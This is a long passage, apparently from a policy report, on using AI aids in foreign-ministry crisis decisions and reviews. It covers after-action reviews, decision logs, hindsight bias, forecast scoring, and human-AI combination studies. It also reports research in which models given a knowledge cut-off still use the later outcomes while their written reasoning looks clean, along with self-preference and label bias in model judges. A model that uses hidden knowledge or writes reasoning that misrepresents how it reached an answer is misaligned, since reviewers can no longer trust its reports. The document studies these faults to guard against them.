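Critics of military decision aids argue that speed and volume can turn human approval into a formality. Under time pressure, people cannot independently verify what the system recommends. As the system improves, people hand over more of their reasoning to it, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways fear that users will gradually lose the skill to do the work themselves. Their approval would then mean little even without time pressure. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses made a similar case to Congress in September.

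Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning involves many specialists, which builds in checks and balances. A logistics officer may know that a bridge is closed, and a lawyer may know that a building is a school. A system that does all their work in a minute saves time but also removes chances for them to object.

The Pentagon sees Maven differently. In testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Stanley (2026) says engineers work with military users to build tools that "amplify human judgment". As evidence, Stanley cites a fourfold increase in users, an eightfold increase in daily AI data consumption and faster targeting. This evidence shows greater use and speed, but not better judgement. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) disputes that Maven has made targeting more accurate.

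The best reply to the critics is that institutions choose how much time and help their reviewers get. Crootof does not think a human in the loop is a sufficient safeguard, but argues that careful design of the whole process can prevent many mistakes. After a 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm, the Pentagon hired about 166 people to do that work, then eliminated their positions under Hegseth. Crootof also cites research on more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed fewer civilians, more of the missions succeeded. The same improvements in training or intelligence could have caused both trends, so this does not prove that more checking makes missions succeed, but it is evidence against the idea that taking more care must worsen results.

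Training, staffing and rules of use can keep a human decision meaningful, but they use up some of the time and money that the system was supposed to save. If an office buys software to produce 1,000 recommendations a day but will neither hire 50 reviewers nor accept fewer recommendations, its human decisions will not be meaningful, as critics argue.

For a foreign ministry the cost is modest, because it makes fewer such decisions. It can write a short set of rules before a crisis:

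- The system produces no more recommendations than staff can check.
- If a record behind a recommendation is older than an agreed limit, the recommendation goes no further until a named official has confirmed the record from another source.
- Whoever approves a recommendation notes what they checked apart from the system's own output.
- If time runs out, the ministry takes only steps that it can reverse.

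Under the last rule, the minister who receives the ranking at 9:55 does not have to sign it. The ministry can send a private protest by 10:00 and tell the allies it will answer on the joint warning at noon. The brigades stay where they are until someone has checked the case for moving them.

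## Assembling the record for a review

Eight months after the minister chose the joint warning, the ministry reviews the decision, and officials already disagree about what happened that week. One remembers telling the minister that the troops were on an exercise, while another is sure that nobody did. The reviewers have to establish who knew what, and when, before they can judge the decision.

### The army's method

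The after-action review comes from the US Army. *Foundations of the After Action Review Process* (Morrison and Meliza, 1999) traces it to the "interviews after combat" of S. L. A. Marshall, an army historian in the Second World War. Marshall could not reconstruct battles from official documents, so he gathered the soldiers straight after the fighting and went through events with them as a group.

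The review replaced a less popular practice in which umpires estimated who had won an exercise, partly from how fast and noisy an attack was, and then lectured the troops on their mistakes. In the early 1970s, the army started recording hits instead. Soldiers wore numbered helmets and had telescopes on their rifles. To score a hit, a soldier had to read an opponent's number, fire a blank and report the number to a controller. Because they now had facts to discuss, participants in the trials met of their own accord to work out what had happened. By the mid-1970s, the army had made these discussions a formal method.

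The U.S. Army's *The Leader's Guide to After-Action Reviews (AAR)* (2013) divides a review into four parts, which amount to four questions:

- What was supposed to happen?
- What did happen?
- What went right or wrong?
- What should we do differently next time, and who will make the change?

A platoon's review takes 30 to 45 minutes and a battalion's about two hours, during the event or immediately afterwards. A facilitator is supposed to ask open questions and let the participants work out the answers, but *We Train Hard, So Why Don't We Always Learn*, published on the Australian Army website The Cove, describes a review in which two people did all the talking and the organisers had written the checklist before the exercise.

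### Effects on later performance

In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), Tannenbaum and Cerasoli pooled 46 samples with 2,136 participants and put the average improvement from debriefs at about 25%. The pooled effect was 0.67 standard deviations, enough to move an average performer from the 50th percentile of the comparison group to the 75th. The 25% matches this rise of 25 percentile points, so it does not mean that people did the task 25% better. Without three extreme results, the rise was 21 points.

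*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser and Arthur, 2020) pooled 61 studies and found a slightly larger effect of 0.79. It also found that objective recordings of the event consistently made reviews more effective, whereas Tannenbaum and Cerasoli had found almost no difference between reviews with and without video or similar aids. The later analysis covers more studies, but the value of a recording is less certain than the value of holding a review.

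These results apply only partly to diplomacy. In Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's data, the average team had about five people and the average review lasted 18 minutes. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations. Such teams soon get another attempt at a similar task, but a ministry may wait ten years for its next border crisis and face it with different staff. The analysis left out reviews whose main purpose was to judge people, which excludes most public inquiries. Many of the studies also did not assign people to reviews at random.

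The evidence applies best to recurring diplomatic tasks, such as preparing the daily brief or running an evacuation drill. A crisis team could spend 20 minutes on the four questions every evening. Even large ministries neglect such debriefs. The U.S. State Department's *After Action Review on Afghanistan* (2022) found that the department had no systematic process for debriefing its crisis staff promptly.

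### The Iraq and Afghanistan inquiries

Reviews of major decisions are far larger. Britain's Iraq Inquiry took 2,578 days from announcement to publication and cost about £10 million, according to SBS's *The Chilcot report in numbers*. Its chairman, Sir John Chilcot, explained the delays in evidence for the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Progress of the Iraq Inquiry* (2015). The inquiry had more than 150,000 government documents and had heard over 150 witnesses. Chilcot admitted that he had underestimated how long the analysis would take, because each line of inquiry led to others.

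At five minutes per document, ten people could read 150,000 documents in about eight months, so reading speed explains little of the delay. A large part of it came from a dispute over what the inquiry could publish. Officials at first held that the public should never see Tony Blair's notes to President George W. Bush. Chilcot would not send draft criticisms to the people concerned until he knew which evidence he could use. He had hoped to start sending them in October 2013, but the two sides did not settle the details until the end of September 2014. Readers still cannot check everything, because the government cleared only a quotation or the gist of some documents, and the Iraq Inquiry warns that nothing further from these is available.

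The State Department's Afghanistan review was much quicker. In 90 days, its team interviewed more than 150 current and former officials and read the relevant documents. The team was able to work this quickly partly because it left out the largest question, whether the two presidents should have withdrawn the troops. It found that senior officials in both administrations had given too little thought to the worst case, and that nobody was sure who in the department was leading evacuation planning.

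Publication took longer than the review. The team finished in March 2022, but Congress did not receive the report until April 2023, after the threat of a subpoena, according to the chairman of the US House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023). The public version that June had 24 of the 87 pages and left out the narrative, which an outsider would need to check the findings.

A wider inquiry, covering all 20 years of the war, is still under way. By July 2026, the Afghanistan War Commission (2026) had held 381 interviews and received about 190,000 pages, a third of them that year. The commission often waits several months for a document it has chosen. Some CIA assessments from 2002 to 2008 exist only on paper in storage, and the agency would give only briefings in place of other documents. The commission began asking for classified computers in February 2024 and got them in September 2025. Its final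 report is now due in August 2027, according to *A Statement From The Co-Chairs Of The Afghanistan War Commission* (Chaudhary and Jackson, 2026).

The Pentagon has its own panel on the Afghanistan withdrawal. In April 2026 its chairman, Sean Parnell, announced in *Statement from Chairman of the Afghanistan Withdrawal Special Review Panel Sean Parnell* that it had reviewed more than nine million documents, compared with about 3,000 in an earlier review. Reading nine million documents at one minute each would take 75 people a year. The panel was less than a year old, so either it had a very large staff or software did much of the sorting. Parnell does not say which, and the total does not show how carefully anyone read the documents that mattered.

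### Where AI can help

Software could therefore speed up reading and sorting, but it cannot grant permission to publish. The border ministry's review is small enough to follow from start to finish.

The reviewers first list the records that ought to exist, such as a minute for every meeting in the minister's diary. A language model then marks 600 of 9,600 documents from the period as relevant. To estimate how many it missed, a reviewer reads 200 of the 9,000 rejected documents, chosen at random, and finds two relevant ones. That suggests the model missed about 90, so the search found roughly 600 of 690, or 87%. Because the sample is small, the true number missed could be anywhere from about 10 to 320. If the review depends on one particular meeting, the reviewers should read everything from that day themselves.

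**Building a timeline.** Each entry needs the date of the event, the date on which the ministry first recorded it, and the date on which the information reached the minister:

| Event | Happened | Ministry recorded it | Reached the minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank trains leave their depot | 7 March | 9 March | 9 March |
| Neighbour fixes 8 April for sending its reservists home | 20 February | 11 March | 13 March |
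| Last brigade leaves the border | 16 April | 16 April | 16 April |

The last column shows that the minister did not know about the reservists from the 11 March cable when making the decision on 12 March. A model that sorted documents only by their own dates would get this wrong, because the cable is dated before the decision. Software can fill in the column from email and distribution records, but it should leave the cell empty if those records are missing.

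The model can extract accounts of the same meeting from testimony and documents and set the passages side by side. It should not blend them into one version. Two officials who disagree about whether anyone mentioned an exercise may be remembering different meetings, and a merged account would hide that possibility.

The State Department's reviewers recommended a central store of lessons and after-action reports. The US Army's newest guidance also covers recording and sharing lessons, according to *TMD publishes training circular to augment FM and ADP 7-0* (U.S. Army, 2025). Language-model assistants search by meaning, which suits such a store because the same problem recurs under different names. A search for "nobody knew who was in charge of the evacuation" could find reports on a flood in one country and a coup in another. Each lesson also needs a note of whether anyone acted on it. Otherwise,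 a reader could take ten reports with the same recommendation as a sign that the ministry had learned the lesson, when it had repeatedly failed to.

**Preparing documents for release.** A program trained on past declassification decisions can predict which cables are still sensitive. Its overall agreement with human reviewers is a poor guide to its safety. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 old cables still contain secrets:

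| Method | Secret cables released | Harmless cables withheld | Agreement with reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 200 | 100 | 97% |
| Program B | 20 | 280 | 97% |
| Release everything | 500 | 0 | 95% |

Programs A and B have the same score, but A releases ten times as many secrets. A ministry could let a program like B clear the cables it rates as safest, then have reviewers check a sample of those and read all the others. Reviewers would then have more time for disputes like the one over Blair's notes, which software cannot settle.

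There is little public evidence on how well AI does any of these tasks in a real inquiry. Research on after-action reviews has mostly concerned other uses of technology. *A systematic review of technology in the after-action review (or debrief)* (Keiser) covers 91 studies and reports that 92% of the reviews used technology in performing the task itself, such as running a simulator. A ministry would have to test each step on its own records, as with the sample of rejected documents.

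### Gaps, causes and sources

An archive never holds everything. In August 2026, Parnell announced that the Pentagon panel had found relevant classified documents hidden in safes, according to Air University's *Review Panel Continues Its Mission as Pentagon Marks Fifth Anniversary*. NOTUS's *Pentagon Claims Hegseth's Afghanistan Withdrawal Probe Found 'Hidden' Files* reports that officials would not disclose what the files contained or exactly where they had been. Outsiders therefore cannot judge their importance. No search tool can find a paper in a safe, a telephone call that nobody noted, or a message on a private phone.

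A language model asked for a narrative may invent details to fill a gap in the records. If the archive holds the options paper and the announcement but no minute of the meeting between them, the model could write that "the minister weighed the options and concluded that a warning carried the least risk". That sentence is plausible, but there is no evidence for it. The list of expected records is the best protection, because reviewers can use it to make the model print "no record found" wherever one is missing.

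Causes are harder to establish. The ministry issued its warning in March and the neighbour withdrew in April, but the neighbour may have planned all along to leave when its exercise ended. A model will readily write that the warning worked, and only the neighbour's own papers could show whether it did. Reviewers rarely see such papers. The Iraq Inquiry, for example, neither requested nor received access to other governments' archives. The reviewers should have the model list each causal claim separately, with the evidence for it and at least one other explanation.

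A model can also expose people who spoke in confidence. The State Department's team strongly recommended respecting interviewees' requests for anonymity, and its report did not cite anyone below senior level. Removing names may not be enough. Chilcot refused to tell MPs even how many people had received draft criticisms, because others could have worked out who they were. A model with access to the staff list and travel records could quickly identify witnesses from similar clues. If an interview mentions an officer who was at the border on Tuesday and speaks the neighbour's language, only one person may fit. The ministry should keep interview files out of its general search and, before releasing a report, have someone use such a model to try to identify the witnesses.

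### The decision log

The army's reviews improved once equipment recorded hits as they happened. A ministry has no such equipment, so its staff have to write the record themselves, before they know how the decision turns out. They need to save the model's full output as well as the question, because the supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model by the time of the review, and even the same version can give a different answer if asked again.

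The ministry should also log the judgement each person made before seeing the AI's, the forecasts, any dissent, and the minister's reasons. Dissenters will write less if they expect punishment, so the ministry should restrict access to the log and keep it out of staff appraisals. Nobody should be able to edit an entry, but people should be able to add dated corrections.

A log for the invented case could fit on one page:

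| Entry | 12 March, 11:40 |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | How to respond to the build-up; allies expect an answer at noon |
| Question to the model | "Draft five options that keep the neighbour's troops on their side of the border and keep our allies' support. Then rank them." |
| Model | Ministry assistant, version 4.2, temperature 0 |
| Sources | 41 documents (list attached); newest satellite image from 11 March, 16:00 |
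| Output | Five options, with two brigades to the border ranked first (full text attached) |
| Checks | Desk officer removed a brigade number that had no source and two videos from last autumn, and rang the ambassador at 10:20 |
| First judgements: crossing by 8 April | Desk officer 15%, ambassador 20%, military analyst 40% |
| Forecast if we take no new steps | Staff average 25%, model 35%, combined 30% |
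| Dissent | Military analyst: a warning alone will not deter them; start the seven days' treaty notice for the brigades now |
| Still unknown | Whether the reservists have a date to go home; we asked the embassy on 10 March and have seen no reply |
| Choice and reasons | Joint warning. It keeps the allies together, and we can still send the brigades later. Sending them now would leave one near the capital |
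| What would change this | Field hospitals or live ammunition near the border |

In November, the reviewers compare the log with the timeline. The embassy's reply about the reservists had reached the ministry on 11 March, the day before the decision, but nobody passed it on until the 13th. Several officials now believe they knew the date all along, and without the log the reviewers might have accepted that. Because they have the log, the reviewers can recommend that during a crisis one duty officer keep the list of open questions and check every incoming cable against it.

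## Judging whether a past decision was sound

The log shows what the minister knew on 12 March, but the reviewers still have to judge whether the choice was sound. A decision is sound if it is a sensible way to pursue the decision-maker's aims, given the information they had or could have obtained in time. Sound and careless decisions can both end well or badly, so the neighbour's withdrawal does not prove that the joint warning was sound.

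### Judging with the ending in mind

Reviewers who know how a crisis ended find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of the original 1975 paper, reports the classic experiments on hindsight. In one, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short account of the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Twenty students estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. The other 80 made the same estimates, but their account also stated one of the outcomes as fact. In three of the four versions, the stated outcome was false.

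| Outcome | Estimate by students who read no ending | Estimate by students who read that this had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (the true ending) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Students who had read a particular ending judged it more likely, whether or not it was true. Across this war and three other events, the increase averaged 10.8 percentage points. The ending also changed which facts they considered important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from early defeats.

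Telling people to ignore the ending helped little. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without it, their estimates still rose by an average of 9.2 points. In the Nepal case, however, the estimate rose clearly for only one of the four endings. In another study, people estimated what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they thought had occurred. Officials who are sure that they saw the withdrawal coming may be misremembering in the same way.

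FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online list of replications, records one later test that reproduced the 1975 results, with 890 participants, and two that did not. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but hiding the outcome has little downside for a review panel.

Outcome bias can affect even reviewers who know exactly how likely each result was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that killed 8% of patients. The decision scored 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven still gave higher ratings to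 decisions that had turned out well.

A later experiment in the same paper led people to prefer the worse decision-maker. Students imagined a partner who drew cards for both of them, with a red card winning $20 for each. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. The partner drew first from the unknown deck and then switched to the half-red one. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but it was a mistake after a red card. After two wins, when the switch had been a mistake, 13 students became more willing to let the partner choose for them again and one became less willing. After two losses, when the switch had made sense, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

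*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first of these experiments online with 692 people and found the bias again.

### How much one failure proves

Outcomes are still evidence, and the question is how much weight they deserve. Suppose that a sound policy fails 30% of the time and a poor one 60%, and that the reviewers think a policy is equally likely to be either. If it fails once, the chance that it was sound is

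(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 0.33

or 33%. One failure lowers the chance from 50% to 33% and no further, however painful the failure was. A terrible failure would count for more only if poor policies were especially likely to fail terribly. One success would raise the chance to 64%, and two failures in independent attempts would lower it to 20%.

The reviewers' initial estimate matters as much as the result. If they had read the file and put the chance that the policy was sound at 80%, one failure would lower that estimate only to 67%. The failure rates also matter, and a panel seldom knows them. If poor policies failed 40% of the time instead of 60%, one failure would lower an estimate of 50% only to 43%.

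Baron and Hershey explain when an outcome deserves weight. It can be evidence of information that the decision-maker had and the reviewers lack, which is useful if officials may be hiding something. It can also improve the estimate of how often a policy fails, which helps with the next decision. But if the reviewers have all the information the decision-maker had, including the true odds, they learn nothing more from the outcome about how good the decision was. A complete log therefore reduces the need to judge by results.

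### A model as a rough yardstick

Reviewers can give a language model the documents a minister had, ask what it would have advised, and compare its answer with the minister's choice. The model has no career or reputation at stake, and it can read the same file 20 times in an afternoon.

| Result | What it may show | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The model recommends the minister's choice | The case for that choice was visible in the file | The model knows how the crisis ended, or a false report misled both |
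| The model recommends something else and points to a fact in the file | The minister or the staff overlooked the fact | The minister knew it but gave more weight to another aim |
| The model recommends something else without a reason that anyone can check | Very little | Chance, or a leaning in the model |

Suppose the reviewers run a model ten times on the 41 documents in the log. It recommends the joint warning six times, neutral observers three times and the brigades once. All three answers that favour observers cite a cable reporting that the neighbour had admitted observers to an exercise two years earlier. The reviewers then find that the cable was not in the minister's brief. This discovery would be just as useful if the model had cited the cable only once.

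The count of six out of ten is much less useful because, as with the simulated crises, it measures the model's behaviour, not the real chances. The model may also have one of the leanings described earlier, and the minister may have had good information that is not in the file, such as an ally's tone on the phone.

The reviewers should not use the ministry's own assistant for this. It ranked the brigades first in March, and if it does so again in November, the second answer won't be independent support for the first.

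### Temporal leakage

A model used as a benchmark for judging a past decision may have learned the outcome from its training data. Telling it to use only what was known on a certain date works poorly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some questions had resolved before any of the models' training data ended, so the answers could have been in that data. The rest had resolved after all nine models' training data ended. The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before 2023. If the models had followed this instruction, they would have done about equally well on both sets.

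The instruction removed only 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much press coverage that models learn their outcomes especially well. A foreign ministry's cases are therefore among those where the instruction works worst.

Human forecasters had similar Brier scores on the older and newer questions, 0.232 and 0.243, so difficulty alone does not explain why the models averaged 0.11 on the older questions and 0.24 on the newer ones. Questions from the last quarter of 2024 provide another check. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204.

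Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably reveal whether it used knowledge from after the cut-off date. When the researchers asked for written reasoning, models trained specially to reason stayed within the cut-off date in 98.8% of their answers, slightly more often than the other models. Yet their advantage on the old questions remained larger than the other models', with a gap in Brier score of 0.097 compared with 0.067. Sometimes the leak is obvious, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash put the chance of any country joining NATO in 2023 at 100% and explained that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified, which they had not done by the cut-off. More often, the reasoning looks like an ordinary argument from past cases that happens to reach the right answer.

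Li and colleagues tested only instructions, not changes to the models themselves, and newer models may behave differently. Until someone shows that they do, reviewers should assume that a model is using the outcome if it could have been exposed to it.

### Remedies and their limits

The most thorough remedy is to use a model trained only on texts written before the outcome. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained one on British and American texts from 1700 to 1913. It could in principle assess the crisis of July 1914 with no information about the world war that followed, but it is too weak to do this in practice. When asked about events before its cut-off, its better version gave the right year and correct details only 6.2% of the time.

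The model had also learned about some later events, including the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to journals that began before 1913, whose later volumes were included because the library catalogue dated every volume by the year the series started. A larger model with a 1930 cut-off recalled 34.5% of earlier events, but it could also name who was US president in 1936.

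*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers a more recent period with twelve small models whose training data end in successive years from 2013 to 2024. To measure leakage, the researchers had the models classify 61,290 headlines as good or bad news for a company's shares. When each year's headlines were given to a model trained only on earlier data, a rating one standard deviation more favourable was associated with a next-day return 0.283 points higher. The figure was 0.330 points, about a sixth more, for the 2024 model, whose training data could include what happened after the headlines appeared. The study shows that leakage can make a model look better than it is, but predicting share prices is very different from judging diplomacy, and models this small could not assess a file of diplomatic cables.

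A ministry reviewing a recent decision can use an ordinary model released before the events, with web search switched off. For a decision made in March, that means a model released by February. The release date is a safer guide than the developer's stated cut-off date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated cut-off, but the release date is a firm limit as long as the developer does not update the model afterwards. Suppliers withdraw old versions, so the ministry should save a copy of a good freely downloadable model once or twice a year. This method won't work for the Iraq war or any other decision older than the available models.

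Reviewers can disguise older cases by changing names, dates and places. But hiding the Cuban Missile Crisis would probably require removing the island, the missiles and the two superpowers, and the advice depends on those facts. Reviewers can ask the model afterwards which real event the case resembles. The disguise has failed if the model identifies the event, but even if it doesn't, its training data about the event may still have affected its answer.

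The choice of documents can reveal the outcome even to a model that knows nothing about it. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor, as saying that after the event a signal is "always crystal clear". A reviewer who knows about the withdrawal will tend to pick out the cables that pointed to it. The model should therefore get the 41 documents listed in the log, including those that turned out to be irrelevant, rather than a new selection.

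### Faults of models as judges

Reviewers may also want a model to grade advice, for instance by judging whether the military analyst argued better for the brigades than the ambassador did for the warning. Irrelevant features are known to affect the grades that models give.

The best language models, when used as judges, have almost stopped favouring whichever answer comes first, which used to be a serious fault. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges two answers to a question and then changed one irrelevant detail, such as the order or tone of the answers. Language models from 2026 hardly ever changed their verdict when the order changed. The paper also tested eight *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text and cost about a thirty-seventh as much. All eight changed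 verdicts when the order changed. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone reduced a typical typed model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, so such a model would probably misjudge a correct dissent written in anger.

The effect of length now varies. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its somewhat older models favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested tended to mark down good answers that had been padded. Models also seem to confuse length with wordiness more than people do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlation between a text's length and its verbosity rating was 0.87 for model judges and 0.44 for people. The same paper warns that adding more model judges does not remove a bias they share.

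The evidence that models favour their own work has become weaker. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 and then rate one another's choices and their own. GPT-5.5 gave its own choices 5.78 out of 7 and the others' 4.92. But the other judges also rated some models' choices highly. After the researchers adjusted for quality and excluded two judges that gave at least 81% of their ratings to two neighbouring scores, the remaining judges favoured their own choices by an average of 0.003 points. Because the models chose from a fixed list, the study does not rule out a preference for their own writing style.

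Labels had a much clearer effect. When the researchers called a set of choices "your own selection", it scored 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, than when they attributed it to another language model. This happened whether or not the label was true.

A panel can deal with several of these faults before the model reads anything. An assistant takes the two pieces of advice, removes the authors' names and any mention of whether a person or a machine wrote them, rewrites both in the same plain tone, and cuts them to a similar length. The model then judges them in both orders, and the panel discards the verdict if it changes with the order.

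### Blaming the wrong adviser

After a failure, officials may try to fix whichever decision aid seems most closely connected with the bad result. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) studied this with 26 people playing a naval battle game. Each player had five aircraft and up to seven turns. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another recommended how many to send against the enemy's. Players made a series of decisions that affected one another and learned their final score only at the end.

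Neither adviser's strategy was the best one. Scores depended mostly on the timing of the defence and less on the timing of the attack, and players did better when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. But after a bad game, players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late, even when they did not change their defence, which had contributed more to the loss.

The researchers inferred whom the players blamed from what the players did next, because they had not yet analysed what the players said about the advisers. The games also varied in difficulty, and the advisers were deliberately made worse in the easy ones, so some players may have been adjusting to the conditions of the previous game. The strategy treated as best was the one that had scored highest, and nobody had proved it optimal. The study had only 26 players, so its result is a reason for caution rather than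 an established rule.

A ministry has the same difficulty, with months between the advice and the result. If the neighbour had attacked after the warning, officials might have blamed the forecasting model, which put the chance of a crossing at 35%, and replaced it. To avoid this, the panel can ask of each aid whether its output was wrong, given its inputs, and whether a correct output would have changed the decision. A correct brigade number would not have changed it, because the desk officer removed the mistaken one. A correct date for the reservists might have changed it, but the delay there was due to people who did not pass on a cable.

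### Scoring the forecasts behind a decision

A panel should judge the forecasts separately from the choice, since a minister can decide well on a bad forecast. In the invented case, the panel can score the first judgements but not the combined forecast of 30%, because that forecast assumed the ministry would take no new steps. No crossing occurred, so the Brier scores are 0.0225 for the desk officer's 15%, 0.04 for the ambassador's 20% and 0.16 for the analyst's 40%. One outcome is not enough to show that the analyst was the worst forecaster.

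To find out whether the minister was right to rely on these people, the panel needs their forecasting record. Staff collect every forecast from several years of reports, leave out those too vague to check, and report how many they left out. Someone who did not write the forecasts then decides whether each predicted event happened. Where a report uses words such as "likely", staff should convert them to probabilities using the office's official scale if it has one. Otherwise, they should calculate accuracy twice, using a high probability for each word and then a low one.

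These 200 forecasts are invented:

| Forecast | Number | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 4 (5%) |
| 50% | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| 80% | 80 | 76 (95%) |

The Brier score is 0.106, and the panel can split it into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration error, here 0.018, is the average squared gap between each forecast and how often events given that forecast happened. Discrimination, here 0.162, measures how far the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. It is the average squared gap between how often events given the same forecast happened and the overall frequency of 50%. Uncertainty depends only on how common the events were, and is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

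These forecasters are good at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their probabilities are too close to 50%. If they had written 5% and 95% instead of 20% and 80%, their score would have been 0.088. A minister who prepared for a one-in-five danger when the real risk was one in twenty would have overreacted because the forecasts were too cautious, not because of poor judgement. The office should test any correction on new questions before adopting it, because a correction fitted to old questions always looks good on them.

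### What would have happened otherwise

To say that the warning worked, the reviewers have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that, but they can estimate it with the odds from before the decision. The combined forecast put the chance of an attack at 30% without new steps. Suppose that a warning cuts the risk by a fifth, to 24%, and never provokes an attack that would not otherwise have occurred. Out of 100 such crises, 76 would stay peaceful after a warning, and 70 of those would have stayed peaceful anyway. The chance that the warning prevented an attack, given that none came, is therefore

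(0.30 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.08

or 8%. The warning could still have been an excellent decision, since it cost little and lowered the risk of a war. But officials who claim that it saved the country are probably wrong.

When the reviewers consider a different choice, they should change as little as possible. They can work through what might have happened if the minister had sent the two brigades on 12 March, but ten years of friendlier policy would have changed so much else that any answer would be guesswork. They should also look only a few steps ahead. If each step has a 70% chance of following from the one before, a five-step story has only about a 17% chance of being right.

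Fischhoff suggests that working back from a known outcome can hide other ways events might have gone, much as solving a maze backwards hides its wrong turnings. Reviewers can counter this by working forward from 12 March and writing down several ways events could have gone, including some in which the warning failed. A language model can help by suggesting possibilities they have missed. It should not estimate on its own how likely each one was, because nobody can score those estimates and a fluent story may seem more likely than it is.

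### An order of work for the panel

The experiments suggest that people cannot simply decide to ignore an outcome, so the panel should see it as late as possible:

1. A records officer who takes no part in the judgement prepares two folders. One contains what had reached the minister by 11:40 on 12 March, and the other what the ministry held but had not passed on. Neither mentions later events.
2. Panel members who do not know the outcome read the minister's folder. Each writes down an option and a probability of attack, then reads the minister's choice and reasons and grades them. Outsiders may be suitable for a minor crisis. For a famous one, nobody will be ignorant of the ending, and the panel should admit that its grades are less reliable.
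3. Another member of staff gives the same folder to two or more models released before the decision, several times each. The panel does not see the answers until its own grades are final.
4. The panel examines each disagreement, among its members as well as with the models, and looks for the fact or the aim that explains it. It does not take a vote in which the models count.
5. The panel opens the second folder and judges how well the ministry served the minister.
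6. The panel learns the outcome. Members may change a grade, but they record the old one and the reason. "It shows that the minister had information missing from the file" is a good reason, while "it ended well" is not.
7. People write the findings and sign them. The models' answers go in an annex, and no finding rests on a model's opinion alone.

In the invented case, the panel might find that the joint warning was sound given what the minister knew, although the staff should have mentioned that the neighbour had once admitted observers. The panel should write that nobody knows whether the warning made the neighbour leave.

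## Measuring whether the aid improved decisions

To find out whether its AI tools help, the ministry has to compare many judgements made with them to many made without them. Finding that the joint warning was sound is not enough, because the minister might have chosen it without the tools, and staff spent part of that week removing the tools' mistakes.

### Three groups, same tasks

The fairest test compares people alone, the system alone, and people with the system, all on the same tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, describe an experiment that did this for several tasks. Two of them came out very differently, although the AI was equally accurate at both:

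| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the bird task, people with AI help scored higher than either people or AI alone. On the hotel reviews, they would have scored four points higher by accepting every AI answer. Without the "AI alone" column, the hotel reviews would have looked like the greater success, with a gain of 14 points compared with 9 for the birds.

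The most important comparison depends on the task. The system is not permitted to make the minister's choice, so the ministry needs to know whether people choose better with the aid than without it. For a forecast, the ministry could use the system's number directly, so it also needs to know whether its officers make that number more or less accurate.

### Pooled results

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023, which gave 370 comparisons. To put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*:

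*g* ≈ (average score with AI − average score of the comparison) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread, and the full formula includes a small correction for small samples. Against people alone, people with AI scored 0.64 higher, enough to lift an average performer to about the 74th percentile. But they did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, was better alone:

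| Experiments | *g* against the better of people or AI alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a fixed set of answers) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (producing text, images or other open content) | +0.19 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

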